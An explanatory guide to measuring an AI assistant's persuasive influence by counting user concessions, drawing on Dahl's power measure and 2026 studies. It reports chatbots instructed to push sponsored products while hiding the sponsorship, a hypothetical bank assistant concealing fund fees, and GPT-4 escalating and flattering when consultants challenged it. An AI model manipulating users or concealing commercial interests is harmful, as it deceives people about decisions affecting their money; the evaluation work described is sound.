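# How to measure an AI system's persuasive influence on users through concessions

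## What a concession shows about influence

Persuasive influence is the change that one party causes in what another believes, prefers or does. Conversational AI systems can influence very many people, including on decisions that matter to them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports that more than 200 million people ask generative AI for financial advice every month. In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system has reason to ask how much it influences its users, and in what direction. One way to find out is to count concessions, which are occasions when a user gives up a position and moves towards the outcome the system serves, and to give more weight to those where the user held the position firmly.

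Suppose Helen keeps £10,000 in a savings account and plans to leave it there. Her bank has instructed the AI assistant in its app to promote a stock fund that carries more risk and earns the bank a fee. Helen asks the assistant about interest rates, and twenty minutes later she has moved the money into the fund.

The *system's goal* is the outcome that someone instructed, designed or rewarded the system to bring about in the user, in this case money in the fund. Helen's *starting position* is what she believed, preferred or intended before the assistant could affect her, which was to leave the money where it was. Her move from that position towards the fund is a *concession*, and would have been one even if she had moved only £2,000. Her *prior commitment* is how firmly she held the starting position, whether because she was certain of it, because it mattered to her or because she would lose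 something by giving it up. A firm position need not be extreme, since a saver can be quite convinced that half in savings and half in shares is right.

*Influence* is the part of the change that the assistant caused. Estimating it requires a *control group* of comparable customers who were not exposed to the assistant's persuasion. Their behaviour shows what would have happened without it.

### Dahl's measure of power

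A customer's purchase of the fund shows that the outcome suits the bank, but not that the assistant influenced him. He may have opened the app intending to buy the fund, in which case the assistant's sales talk made no difference. The political scientist Robert Dahl used a traffic example to make the same point in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A man on a street corner "commands" all drivers to keep to the right, and they all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends cars left or right at a junction where most would go straight ahead does have power. Dahl's definition is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He used "power" and "influence" interchangeably here and confined the relation to people. Applying it to an AI system is therefore an extension, but the arithmetic is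 the same when A is not a person.

Researchers still use measures that record only the outcome. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of a tool that warns people about manipulative turns in AI conversations, defines the compliance rate as the share of steered decisions in which the participant chose the option the scenario favoured. Comparing this rate between people with and without the warnings can show whether the warnings work. The rate alone is a poor measure of how strongly the AI steers people, because it includes decisions in which the participant would have chosen that option anyway.

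Dahl's measure removes those people. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does x when A does not. The amount of A's power over B with respect to x is then

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 savers like Helen move money into the fund after talking with the assistant, while 100 of 1,000 comparable savers do so without talking with it. Then p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.10 and M is 0.20. About 100 of the 300 concessions would have happened anyway, and the assistant caused about 200, provided that it discouraged nobody from buying the fund. If it did discourage some savers who would otherwise have bought, it must have persuaded more than 200 others to reach the same total. Dividing M by 0.90, the share who would not have moved money anyway, gives the persuasion rate. These figures don't identify which savers the assistant persuaded. Nobody can observe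 Helen both with and without the conversation, so the control group is used to estimate what savers like her would have done without it.

When p₁ equals p₂, M is zero and A has no power over B in that matter. M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does x if A acts and never does it otherwise. M is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do x. Dahl imagined a father who tells his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which always makes the son go swimming instead. A pushy assistant could have this effect on savers, but a count of concessions would miss it because a count can't be negative.

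M does not depend on what A intends, but measuring it requires deciding which response counts as positive. For an AI system, the system's goal determines which one. Dahl set two further conditions, which also guide data collection. A and B must have some connection, so a customer who never opened the chat cannot have conceded to it. A's action must also come before B's response. Dahl described a company president whose top officials immediately comply with every new policy. An investigator then learns that the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president first. Without a record of who held which position and when, the investigator would have credited the president with influence that belonged to the head of sales.

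A control group can change the conclusion about whether a chatbot influenced people. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice beforehand with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the chatbot's advice far more convincing than the human advice, by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after a talk with the chatbot, £28.30 after a talk with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The amount people named before the chat strongly predicted the amount they settled on. The researchers had given the chatbot no side to argue for, so the result is no evidence that a system with a goal would fail to move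 people. The evidence that the chatbot made no difference compared with no advice was also weak, and a small effect remains possible.

### Why a firm position tells more

Max Weber defined power as the chance to realise one's will "even against the resistance of others" (quoted in Who Rules America's *studying power*). By the same intuition, a concession seems to show more influence when someone abandons a settled plan than when they were already wavering. Dahl's formula makes this intuition more precise.

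In a hypothetical group of 100 savers loosely attached to their accounts, 40 would move to the fund without the assistant and 50 would move with it. In another group of 100 who are firmly attached, 2 would move without the assistant and 12 would move with it. M is 0.10 in both groups. If the assistant deterred nobody from moving, 40 of the 50 concessions in the loosely attached group would have happened anyway, compared with 2 of the 12 in the firmly attached group. A randomly chosen concession therefore has a 1 in 5 chance of having been caused by the assistant in the loosely attached group and a 5 in 6 chance in the firmly attached group.

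Prior commitment affects how much a single concession proves. It does not by itself make M larger, although a low p₂ leaves more room for a large M. In Dahl's example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, but a threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M for the threat is 0.98.

The argument assumes that people with firm positions keep them when nobody tries to persuade them, and this assumption needs checking. Helen may have been certain about her savings account until the bank cut its interest rate that morning. If so, p₂ was high that day even if she had been firm the week before, and her concession is weak evidence that the assistant influenced her. Unlike a questionnaire about her certainty, a control group that received the same news would reveal this.

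Researchers also can't simply add concessions up. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale, and he left each researcher to decide which cases are comparable. For example, someone has to judge how ten customers who each move £50 compare with one who moves her life savings before counting them in the same total.

### Inclination, decision and success

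When Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank United States senators by influence, they had the recorded votes but no record of what each senator had wanted or worked for beforehand. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it will rank at the top, even though the Senate has power over him, not the other way around.

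A chatbot that agrees with its users poses the same difficulty. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues also had the model make the decision alone, and it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested a donation in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. The researchers explain this by saying that the model accommodated the user's perspective. Anyone who measured its influence by how closely final donations matched its suggestions would credit it with views it had adopted from the users.

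In one mathematical model of voting, each voter begins with an *inclination*, yes (+1) or no (−1). The voters influence one another, and each then makes a *decision*, which may differ from the inclination. A rule such as majority voting turns these decisions into a group decision. In 1982 Hoede and Bakker proposed an index of a voter's "decisional power". Its later, generalised form is the share of all possible combinations of inclinations in which the group decision agrees with the voter's inclination, minus the share in which it does not. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2007), in *Influence Indices*, call this a kind of "net" success and object mainly that it hides the step at which voters influence one another.

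*A model of influence in a social network* (Grabisch and Rusinowska, 2010) shows the fault with the example of a family voting on a Sunday bicycle trip. The parents always keep to their own inclinations. The child follows them when they agree and keeps to his own inclination when they disagree. Three people with two possible inclinations each make eight combinations. The child's inclination matches the family's decision in six and differs in two, so his index is (6 − 2)/8, or 1/2. The mother and the father also score 1/2, so the index gives the child, who influences nobody, the same score as the two people who influence him.

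Their remedy is to count only the cases that began with disagreement. They measure the parents' joint influence by taking the combinations in which both parents lean one way and the child the other, and finding the share in which the child decides as the parents leaned, which is 1. The child's influence on either parent is 0. The mother's individual influence depends on how one counts. She and the child disagree in four combinations, and he decides as she leaned in two of them, which gives 1/2. But the father agreed with her in both of those. If one counts only the combinations in which the father also disagreed with her, her influence is 0.

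Counting concessions follows a similar logic. A customer who already wanted the fund cannot concede to the assistant, so his choice counts only as a success for the bank. Grabisch and Rusinowska also cite an identity due to Barry, success = decisiveness + luck, where a lucky voter is one who gets the result he voted for and would have got the same result had he voted the other way. An assistant is lucky in much the same sense when its customers were already going to choose the fund.

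One step in their reasoning does not apply to Helen. They assume that a voter who departs from his inclination must have been influenced by the others in the network. Helen might have changed her mind on her own, or after talking with her brother. The record of her starting position shows that she moved, but we still need Dahl's p₂ to tell how often savers like her move without the assistant.

### Movement, cause and means

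In Helen's case, an evaluator therefore has to determine separately whether she changed her position, whether the assistant caused the change, and whether it used legitimate means.

Researchers can tell whether a user's view changed by comparing a record of it from before the conversation with one from after. Rahman and colleagues did this with 240 participants, who ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, talked with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then ranked the stocks again. Participants whose first ranking already matched the AI's could not move closer to it.

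It is harder to establish what caused people to change their rankings. When the AI tied its arguments to the participant's own circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The tailored arguments also produced more movement towards the AI's ranking. The researchers assigned people to these versions at random, so they can attribute the difference to the tailoring. But all the participants talked with an AI, so the 35.0% includes an unknown number who would have changed their ranking after a second look at the same company data. Participants rated the AI as no more trustworthy, intelligent or correct when it tailored its arguments, so asking for their opinion of it would not have revealed the effect, although they did report feeling more influenced. In the donation experiment, ratings were high but there was no detectable effect on what people gave.

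*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, distinguishes between two means of influence, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. If the assistant told Helen truthfully that inflation was reducing the value of her savings, and she thought it over and agreed, her change of mind was legitimate. If it concealed the fund's fees, it manipulated her. She concedes in both cases, and M could be the same.

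Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often the model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with a control group that read information cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison isolates what the conversation added to one-sided information. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. An auditor therefore has to both count the concessions and read the assistant's transcripts for manipulative cues, because a high count of one does not imply a high count of the other.

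## Counting concessions or counting disagreements

A bank that runs an assistant like Helen's can see from its ordinary logs how often customers turn down the assistant's advice, but it usually has no record of what those customers wanted before they opened the app. Evaluators may therefore judge influence from *visible disagreement*, which is open resistance that an observer can record, such as an objection, an override or a rejected suggestion. A low rate of visible disagreement could mean that the assistant strongly influences its users, or that users are content and nobody is pushing them. The rate alone is not enough to tell which, because it does not show how many users had anything to resist.

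### Measures of visible disagreement

The *override rate* is the share of a system's recommendations that users replace with a choice of their own. If the assistant recommends the fund to 1,000 customers and 50 keep their money elsewhere, the rate is 5%. The bank needs only a log that stores the recommendation and the final choice separately. This costs very little and covers every customer, not just those who answer surveys. But it works only where the system makes a recognisable recommendation. If the assistant never names the fund and spends the conversation on how inflation reduces the value of savings, the customer has no recommendation to override.

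Counting *objections per conversation* covers that kind of persuasion too. Someone has to read the transcripts, or check the software that reads them, and needs a rule for what counts as an objection. "Why this fund?" may express doubt or curiosity, so two people should apply the rule to the same sample and compare their counts. The figure also depends on how much the assistant argues, since ten claims give a customer more to dispute than two. Counting objections per claim reduces this effect. The bank also has to store and read private conversations about money, which many customers would rather it did not.

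Writing and coding tools can easily log rejected suggestions, but people often accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it, so the tool also has to track the text through to its final version. Acceptance may also mean only that the suggestion fixed a comma. Saumure and Meyer avoided this second problem in *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?* by asking participants to write a message expressing an opinion before they saw any suggestion. ChatGPT then offered a revision that was either more positive or more negative than the original, so participants who accepted it moved away from what they had just written. The revisions substantially influenced what people communicated, and people whose first message was negative resisted less than those whose first message was positive. The experiment shows how a log of rejected suggestions can also record concessions if the user's original text is saved.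 However, it measured what people wrote, which can change without a change in how they feel.

Finally, an evaluator can ask users whether they felt pressed, which picks up pressure they never objected to aloud. Answering takes users' time, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Such reports can be somewhat informative. In Rahman and colleagues' stock-ranking experiment, the reports matched the effect of the tailored arguments. But they miss pressure that people don't notice, just as a count of objections misses inaccurate claims that people don't notice.

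### Three assistants with the same override rate

In this invented example, three banks each run an assistant that recommends the fund to 1,000 customers, and 50 customers at each bank decline. Before the conversation, every customer stated where they planned to keep the money and rated how firmly they held that plan from 0 to 10. Each bank also has a control group of 1,000 comparable customers who used the app without the assistant. Nobody who planned to buy the fund changed their mind.

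| | Shared views | Indifference | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Planned to buy the fund | 940 | 100 | 100 |
| Bought the fund after the conversation | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Concessions | 10 | 850 | 850 |
| Average firmness of those who conceded | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Bought the fund in the control group | 940 | 500 | 110 |
| Dahl's M | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

At the first bank, nearly everyone came to buy the fund. At the second, customers had their money in savings because they had never got round to moving it, and they gave "savings" as their plan without caring much. Customers at the third bank had chosen savings deliberately and meant to stay there.

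A record of plans and choices distinguishes the first bank, with 10 concessions, from the other two, with 850 each, but not the second from the third. To tell those two apart, the evaluator needs the question about firmness, the control group, or preferably both. Without the assistant, half of the indifferent customers would still have ended up in the fund, perhaps by tapping the first offer on the screen, compared with only about one in nine customers at the third bank.

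Indifferent customers can still be influenced. An M of 0.45 means that the second assistant moved the savings of a net 450 people, which matters a good deal if the fund is bad. The low firmness score means that the assistant had little resistance to overcome. M is the main measure for a regulator worried about where the money goes. Judging whether the assistant can talk people out of settled plans also requires the firmness scores.

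### The dispute over New Haven

Political scientists argued over a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they were trying to establish who ran American cities. Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut (Baldwin, *The Faces of Power Revisited*). According to Lukes's *Power* (2021, first published in 1974), Dahl noted for each decision who had initiated a proposal that was adopted, who had vetoed someone else's, and who had seen their own turned down. He counted these as successes and defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. These were different people in each of the three areas, a finding that became known as the pluralist conclusion.

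Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, argued that open conflict comes closest to an experimental test of power. When two sides want different things, an observer can test their power by seeing who prevails. In Dahl's terms, a customer who overrides the assistant has vetoed its proposal. An override rate counts these vetoes but leaves out the customers who wanted something else and gave way, even though their concessions are the best evidence of the assistant's influence.

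Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl's tally starts too late, after something has already settled which proposals come up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they use the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In an example they took from a study of a small town called Springdale, school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. Anyone counting objections would have wrongly concluded that the administrators were satisfied.

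An assistant can narrow a conversation in a similar way. If it compares the fund only with the bank's other funds, Helen may never consider whether to leave her savings alone. She can't reject an option nobody has raised, or defend one that has dropped out of the discussion.

Bachrach and Baratz also showed that people can comply with the same order for many different reasons. They imagined a Southern town in which white citizens obey a federal court's order to desegregate. Local officials fear punishment for contempt of court, and businessmen fear a boycott. Some moderates find the ruling reasonable, while others think it wrong but respect the judicial process. Another group rejects both the ruling and the process but goes along with people whose good opinion it values. Most people in the town simply conform, barely aware that they have reversed their earlier position.

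A count of refusals is zero for all of them. Asking people whether they felt pressed would probably identify the officials and businessmen, but not the large group of people who never noticed they had changed. Bachrach and Baratz call this last case manipulation, because people comply without recognising the source or the exact nature of the demand. A before-and-after record is particularly useful here because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering what they used to think.

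Disagreement can also be low because the party making the requests asks only for what it will get. Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. In Bachrach and Baratz's illustration, a president sends Congress only bills that most members will like, and Congress passes all of them. His perfect record does not show that he has power over Congress, since he chose the bills to suit its members.

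An assistant could achieve an equally good record by choosing which users receive its recommendation. Suppose 1,000 people use the app, and it recommends the fund only to the 200 who ask about higher returns. If 190 of them buy it, the override rate is 5%. But if 180 of those buyers had already planned to buy it, there were only 10 concessions among 1,000 users. The evaluator should therefore start from everyone who used the assistant, not just those who received the recommendation. Baldwin reports that Dahl revised his definition of power in 1976, after work by his student Jack Nagel, so that it began with A's preferences. One advantage was that this made anticipated reactions easier to account for. The equivalent for an AI system is to start with the system's goal and measure how far users moved towards it, whatever the system recommended.

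Users can anticipate reactions too. A customer who has learned that the AI system answers every objection with another four paragraphs may stop objecting, much as the Springdale administrators did.

Lukes added a further kind of power, which shapes what people perceive, believe and want so that they have no grievance. If the assistant has already persuaded Helen to want the fund, she won't object when it recommends the fund. The more completely an assistant persuades users, the less disagreement remains to count at the end.

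Baldwin thinks this history has treated Dahl unfairly. *Who Governs?* used six practical measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of them, the ability to initiate and veto proposals. Dahl's general definition of power also covers agenda-setting and the shaping of desires, as Lukes later conceded. If Baldwin is right, the dispute was mostly about measurement. Evaluating an AI system's influence raises the same problem, because an evaluator who fully accepts Dahl's definition can still miss most of the influence by counting overrides.

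### Whether anyone can test unobserved power

The pluralists had a good reply. If power can operate without visible conflict, what evidence would show that it was absent? Polsby complained that a researcher who may assign "real" interests to people can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. No observation could then prove him wrong. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, added that research on nondecisions needs data that are hard or impossible to get. He noted that nobody, including those who introduced the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on it. Lukes does cite one empirical application, Matthew Crenson's book on air pollution, published the same year as Wolfinger's article.

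Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this reply. They granted that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that a researcher can observe the grievance and the rules and values that keep it from becoming an issue. They also thought researchers could infer people's reasons from close observation of what they do, as courts infer intent. That still leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. Baldwin gives an example from Lukes's discussion of steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with poisonous air. Lukes repeatedly assumed that cleaner air would not cost them their jobs. If it would have, their silence might have been a reasonable choice of jobs over cleaner air.

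Recording a user's starting position removes much of the guesswork. Helen's stated plan conflicts with the bank's instructions to the assistant even if she never voices disagreement, and nobody has to decide what is really good for her. The claim that the assistant influences people like her can also be shown to be false, for instance if customers who talk with it invest in the fund no more often than the control group does.

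Lukes originally held that A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary to B's interests. He later called this a mistake, since a powerful person can also advance other people's interests. Baldwin would go further and leave interests out of the definition of power altogether, so that researchers can still study how power and interests are related. Similarly, an evaluator can first count Helen's move as a concession and then work out whether the fund was good for her.

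The record meets only part of Lukes's challenge, because it captures changes between the two measurements but not views that the system helped to form before the first one. The choice of questions also limits what it can show. If the questionnaire covers only savings and the bank's fund, it will not reveal that Helen would have liked to hear about cheaper funds elsewhere. Asking some open questions before the assistant can frame the choice would reduce this problem.

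### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Users who often disagree openly with an AI system may still be influenced by it. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Walsh describes a study of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees who used OpenAI's GPT-4 (*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Kate Kellogg and colleagues). The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

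Many consultants asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, and it responded with more statistics and other material supporting its original recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that users had not requested much of this material and that its volume could lead them to override their own expert judgement. When consultants pushed further, the model apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but its conclusion stayed the same. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and attempts at rapport. In one reply, it apologised for "the confusion" and then said the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

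Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, while Walsh describes 72 who tried to check the model's output. Probably 244 took part and 72 of them tried to check it. If so, the other 172 did not try, and in a count of objections they would appear to agree with GPT-4, although some may have been busy and others may have had no view about clothing brands.

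*Is AI persuasion bombing you*, a summary by the training firm Skills4Good AI, reports that all 132 attempts at validation led to escalation instead of correction. A result this uniform deserves some caution, because it depends on how the researchers classified the replies. Even an honest reply to a consultant who asks for a justification would contain more argument and more figures. The commentator Stephen Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model was not necessarily defending an error when it defended its recommendation. He adds that the model dates from 2023, so the findings may not hold for current systems.

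The published summaries describe what the model wrote but not how many consultants switched to its recommendation, which is a bigger gap for measuring influence. Randazzo told Walsh that the person ends up persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. This is plausible, but testing it would take a different design. Each consultant would write down a preferred brand before using the model. The researchers would then randomly assign some consultants to the usual replies and others to short, neutral replies containing the same facts. Comparing how many in each group adopted the brand the model recommended would show what the escalation added. Asking consultants privately which brand they believed in would help separate those the model had persuaded from those who had given up arguing.

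An evaluator would also have to decide what GPT-4's goal was, since nobody had instructed it to favour a particular brand. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, told Walsh that the logic of such systems is "designed for adoption and stickiness". On that view, the goal is to get users to accept the output, and a consultant who drops her own choice for the model's has made a concession. An evaluator who rejects that view could still measure the change in her choice, but couldn't call it a concession.

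### Choosing a measure and reporting both

Visible disagreement is the better measure when the question is whether users resist the system. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a system's mistakes needs to know whether they override it. It can insert recommendations it knows to be wrong into a supervised test and count how many the doctors reject. A low override rate in that test is clearly bad, because the hospital knows the doctors should have disagreed. Objections are also useful for day-to-day monitoring. If they double after a software update, the company can start reading transcripts the same afternoon, whereas a controlled study of concessions may take weeks. In old logs that don't record users' starting positions, objections may be the only thing to count.

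Concessions are a better measure than disagreements of how far a system moves people towards its goal. They are harder to measure, because ordinary logs contain neither users' starting positions nor a control group. Counting concessions also misses some of the harm that pressure does. For example, a customer who argues with the assistant for half an hour and leaves angry, without moving her savings, has conceded nothing, but a count of disagreements would include her objections.

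Evaluators should report both concessions and disagreements, and link them for each user. Two banks could each have 100 customers who planned to stay in savings, of whom 30 object during the conversation and 30 end up in the fund. Both banks would report an objection rate of 30% and a concession rate of 30%. At the first bank, the 30 who objected are the same 30 who conceded. The evaluator should then read what the assistant wrote after each objection, since it may have worn people down or answered them well. At the second bank, all 30 concessions came from the 70 customers who never objected. A complaints team that studied the objections there would be reading only conversations in which nobody conceded.

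## Recording the system's goal and the user's starting position

An evaluator has to record both the system's goal and the user's starting position before the conversation starts. Suppose Helen's bank waited until the results were in to record the goal, and then looked at twenty things customers might have done, from buying the fund to opening the app more often. Even if the assistant had influenced nobody, a test with a one in twenty chance of a false alarm would on average flag one of the twenty outcomes, and the bank could then claim that this outcome had been the goal.

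To prevent this, the evaluator writes down and dates the goal, and preferably registers it publicly, before collecting any data. The goal has to be specific enough for someone else to apply, such as "The customer moves money from savings into the stock fund within 30 days." "Better customer outcomes" is too vague because almost any change could qualify.

### Instructions, commercial interests and learned tendencies

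A system's goal is easiest to establish when it is written in the system's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The prompt, which anyone checking the study can read, told the model to persuade the user to support a stated position, to strengthen the support of those who already agreed, and not to reveal this aim. Among participants who received no disclosure about the chatbot, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.

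However, the model may not follow its instructions. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr pretested the opening messages, the model refused in five of ten runs to argue for a flat tax that would raise taxes on people with lower incomes. After they softened the wording, it complied in all ten. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of conversations to confirm that the system is pursuing the recorded goal. The record should also include the prompt's version and date, because a company can change a prompt overnight.

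Outsiders rarely see the prompt and may have to infer the goal from a commercial interest, such as the fee that Helen's bank earns on the fund. Price lists and contracts can provide evidence of that interest, but it may not influence the model. The bank could profit from the fund while its assistant describes every account in the same neutral way. A company can also have several interests. For example, a bank that charges both a fee for each trade and a yearly percentage can gain when customers switch often and when they stay put. The evaluator should name the payment behind each possible goal and score the goals separately.

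The hardest goal to record is an unstated tendency that a model learned in training. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who recorded their views aloud without talking to a model. The researchers told the model to defend one position with some participants and the opposite position with others, and gave it no position with another group. Opinions in that group still moved towards "not far enough". The model also shifted opinions more when it had to defend that side than the other.

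Training may have rewarded answers that lean this way, which would make the tendency a goal in the sense used here. But the model may also have had better arguments for one side, and the shift alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

An evaluator can find out which way a model leans by having it make the decision alone, as Maier and colleagues did with the charity donation, or by observing ordinary discussions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) recorded people's attitudes to policy proposals, then assigned three-quarters of them to discuss the topic with a chatbot that had been given no side to promote. The rest chatted with it about travel. If attitudes in the first group shift consistently in one direction and those in the travel group don't, the evaluator has a candidate goal. The evaluator then writes it down and tests it on new people, so that the data that suggested the goal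 aren't also used to confirm it. Some systems show no consistent direction, which leaves no outcome to count concessions towards.

### Assigning the goal at random

If the bank's assistant promotes the stock fund to everyone and many savers buy it, the assistant may have persuaded them, or the fund may have had good press that month. Random assignment can separate these explanations. Suppose the bank also sells a bond fund, and a coin toss for each customer decides which fund the assistant promotes. News about the stock fund reaches both groups alike. If 24% buy the stock fund when the assistant promotes it and 9% buy it when the assistant promotes bonds, the assistant's goal accounts for the 15-point difference, apart from chance variation. Part of that difference may come from the bond pitch drawing people away from stocks, so the bank still needs a group that hears no pitch to measure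 the effect of the stock pitch alone.

Random assignment also shows how often users would reach the system's outcome by coincidence. In Rahman and colleagues' stock-ranking experiment, three companies could be ranked in six ways. The researchers rotated the AI through all six rankings as participants arrived, regardless of their answers, and used each ranking ten times in every group of 60. Like random assignment, this rotation meant that participants who ignored the AI would have finished on its ranking about one time in six, however popular any company was.

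Giving the model opposing goals can also separate the effect of an instruction from that of a learned tendency to favour one side. Suppose opinions move 12 points towards one side when the model argues for it, but only 4 points towards the other side when the model argues for that one. If the two effects simply add up, the instruction moves opinions 8 points towards the assigned side and the tendency moves them 4 points towards the first side, since 8 + 4 = 12 and 8 − 4 = 4. The estimate for the tendency would include any drift that happens without a conversation, which a control group can measure.

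A design loses these advantages if the AI's goal depends on the user's first answer. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the AI always argued against the participant's initial stance, so every participant had a position to concede. But the answer scale had six steps from 0 to 100 and no midpoint, so a person with no real view might choose 60 one day and 40 the next. The change would count as movement towards the AI's side whichever answer came first. Only a control group can show how much of the movement comes from unstable answers like these.

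It is also harder to tell how much a system influenced users if it had the same goal with all of them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for an invented city's flood barriers. An assistant then argued against the experts. Its four versions differed in warmth and in whether they tied explanations to the participant's background. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget went on to reject it. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they can compare them. But having the assistant defend the experts with half of the participants would have helped to show how many might have changed their minds anyway.

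A drawback of assigning the goal at random is that it measures how well a system can promote whatever goal it receives, whereas a bank chooses its goal for profit and may direct the pitch at the customers most likely to accept. It would also be hard to justify randomly steering people's real savings into a risky fund. Akbulut and colleagues avoided putting real savings at risk by having British participants divide an imaginary £1,000 between two invented funds while the model argued for either the safer or the riskier one.

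### Sponsored books in AI shopping conversations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, combined a commercial goal with random assignment. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly marked one in five of the books they saw as sponsored, so people would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time if sponsorship made no difference. This would be true even if everyone wanted the same bestseller, because the software would mark it as sponsored for about a fifth of them.

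Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models, which showed five books at a time. In the placement version, the sponsored book came first, but the prompt told the model to ignore sponsorship. In the active version, the prompt told the model to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to mention the sponsorship. A labelled version warned participants and marked the sponsored books. In the concealed version, the prompt also told the model to persuade subtly enough that nobody would notice.

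| Version | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, active persuasion with labels and warning | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the model had promoted. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, averaged over all participants, with a zero for those who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias under active persuasion and 14.6% under concealed persuasion, although most of those who did could say which books the model had favoured.

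The search result could easily be due to chance. The 34.4-point difference between the placement and active versions is the best estimate of what the instruction to persuade added, because both versions used the same chat window and put the sponsored book first. Labels and a warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, which could also be due to chance. Concealment lowered it by 20.5 points but still left it at twice the chance level. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026, two weeks after finishing the other three, so comparisons between the two sets also depend on the two groups of participants being alike.

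The placement version also shows that a commercial interest alone doesn't establish what a model is doing. That version included sponsored books too, but the model described them in much the same language as the others. Under active persuasion, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals and often added reservations about the rivals. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these reservations, but the link may not be causal because the model chose its own tactics.

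Compared with chance, active persuasion led a net 41 in every 100 shoppers to choose a sponsored book, but the experiment can't show what those shoppers gave up. Beforehand, shoppers answered a questionnaire about how many books they read, in which formats, and whether things like author, genre or ratings mattered most to them, but not about which book or genre they wanted that day. Someone who came for a particular novel and left with a sponsored memoir therefore looks the same in the results as someone who would have taken anything. The data establish influence, but they aren't enough to count concessions or sort them by prior commitment.

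In a later test, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no reliable difference between versions, and the researchers conclude that the persuasion had produced genuine conviction. But the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people in every version gave theirs up for $1. Many may not have cared which book they got. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions and by 1.2 points in the search version.

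Shoppers' opening messages to the chatbot could roughly record what they wanted, but not how much they wanted it. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries on shopping pages, used a better method. Participants saw a product's title, picture and description and rated how they felt about it before any AI summary appeared. A bookshop could similarly ask each shopper, before the chat starts, to name a genre or title and say how much they would mind getting something else.

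### Measuring how firmly a user holds a position

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists argument and guides behavior. No single question measures all of this, so an evaluator should record several things about Helen before she talks with the assistant.

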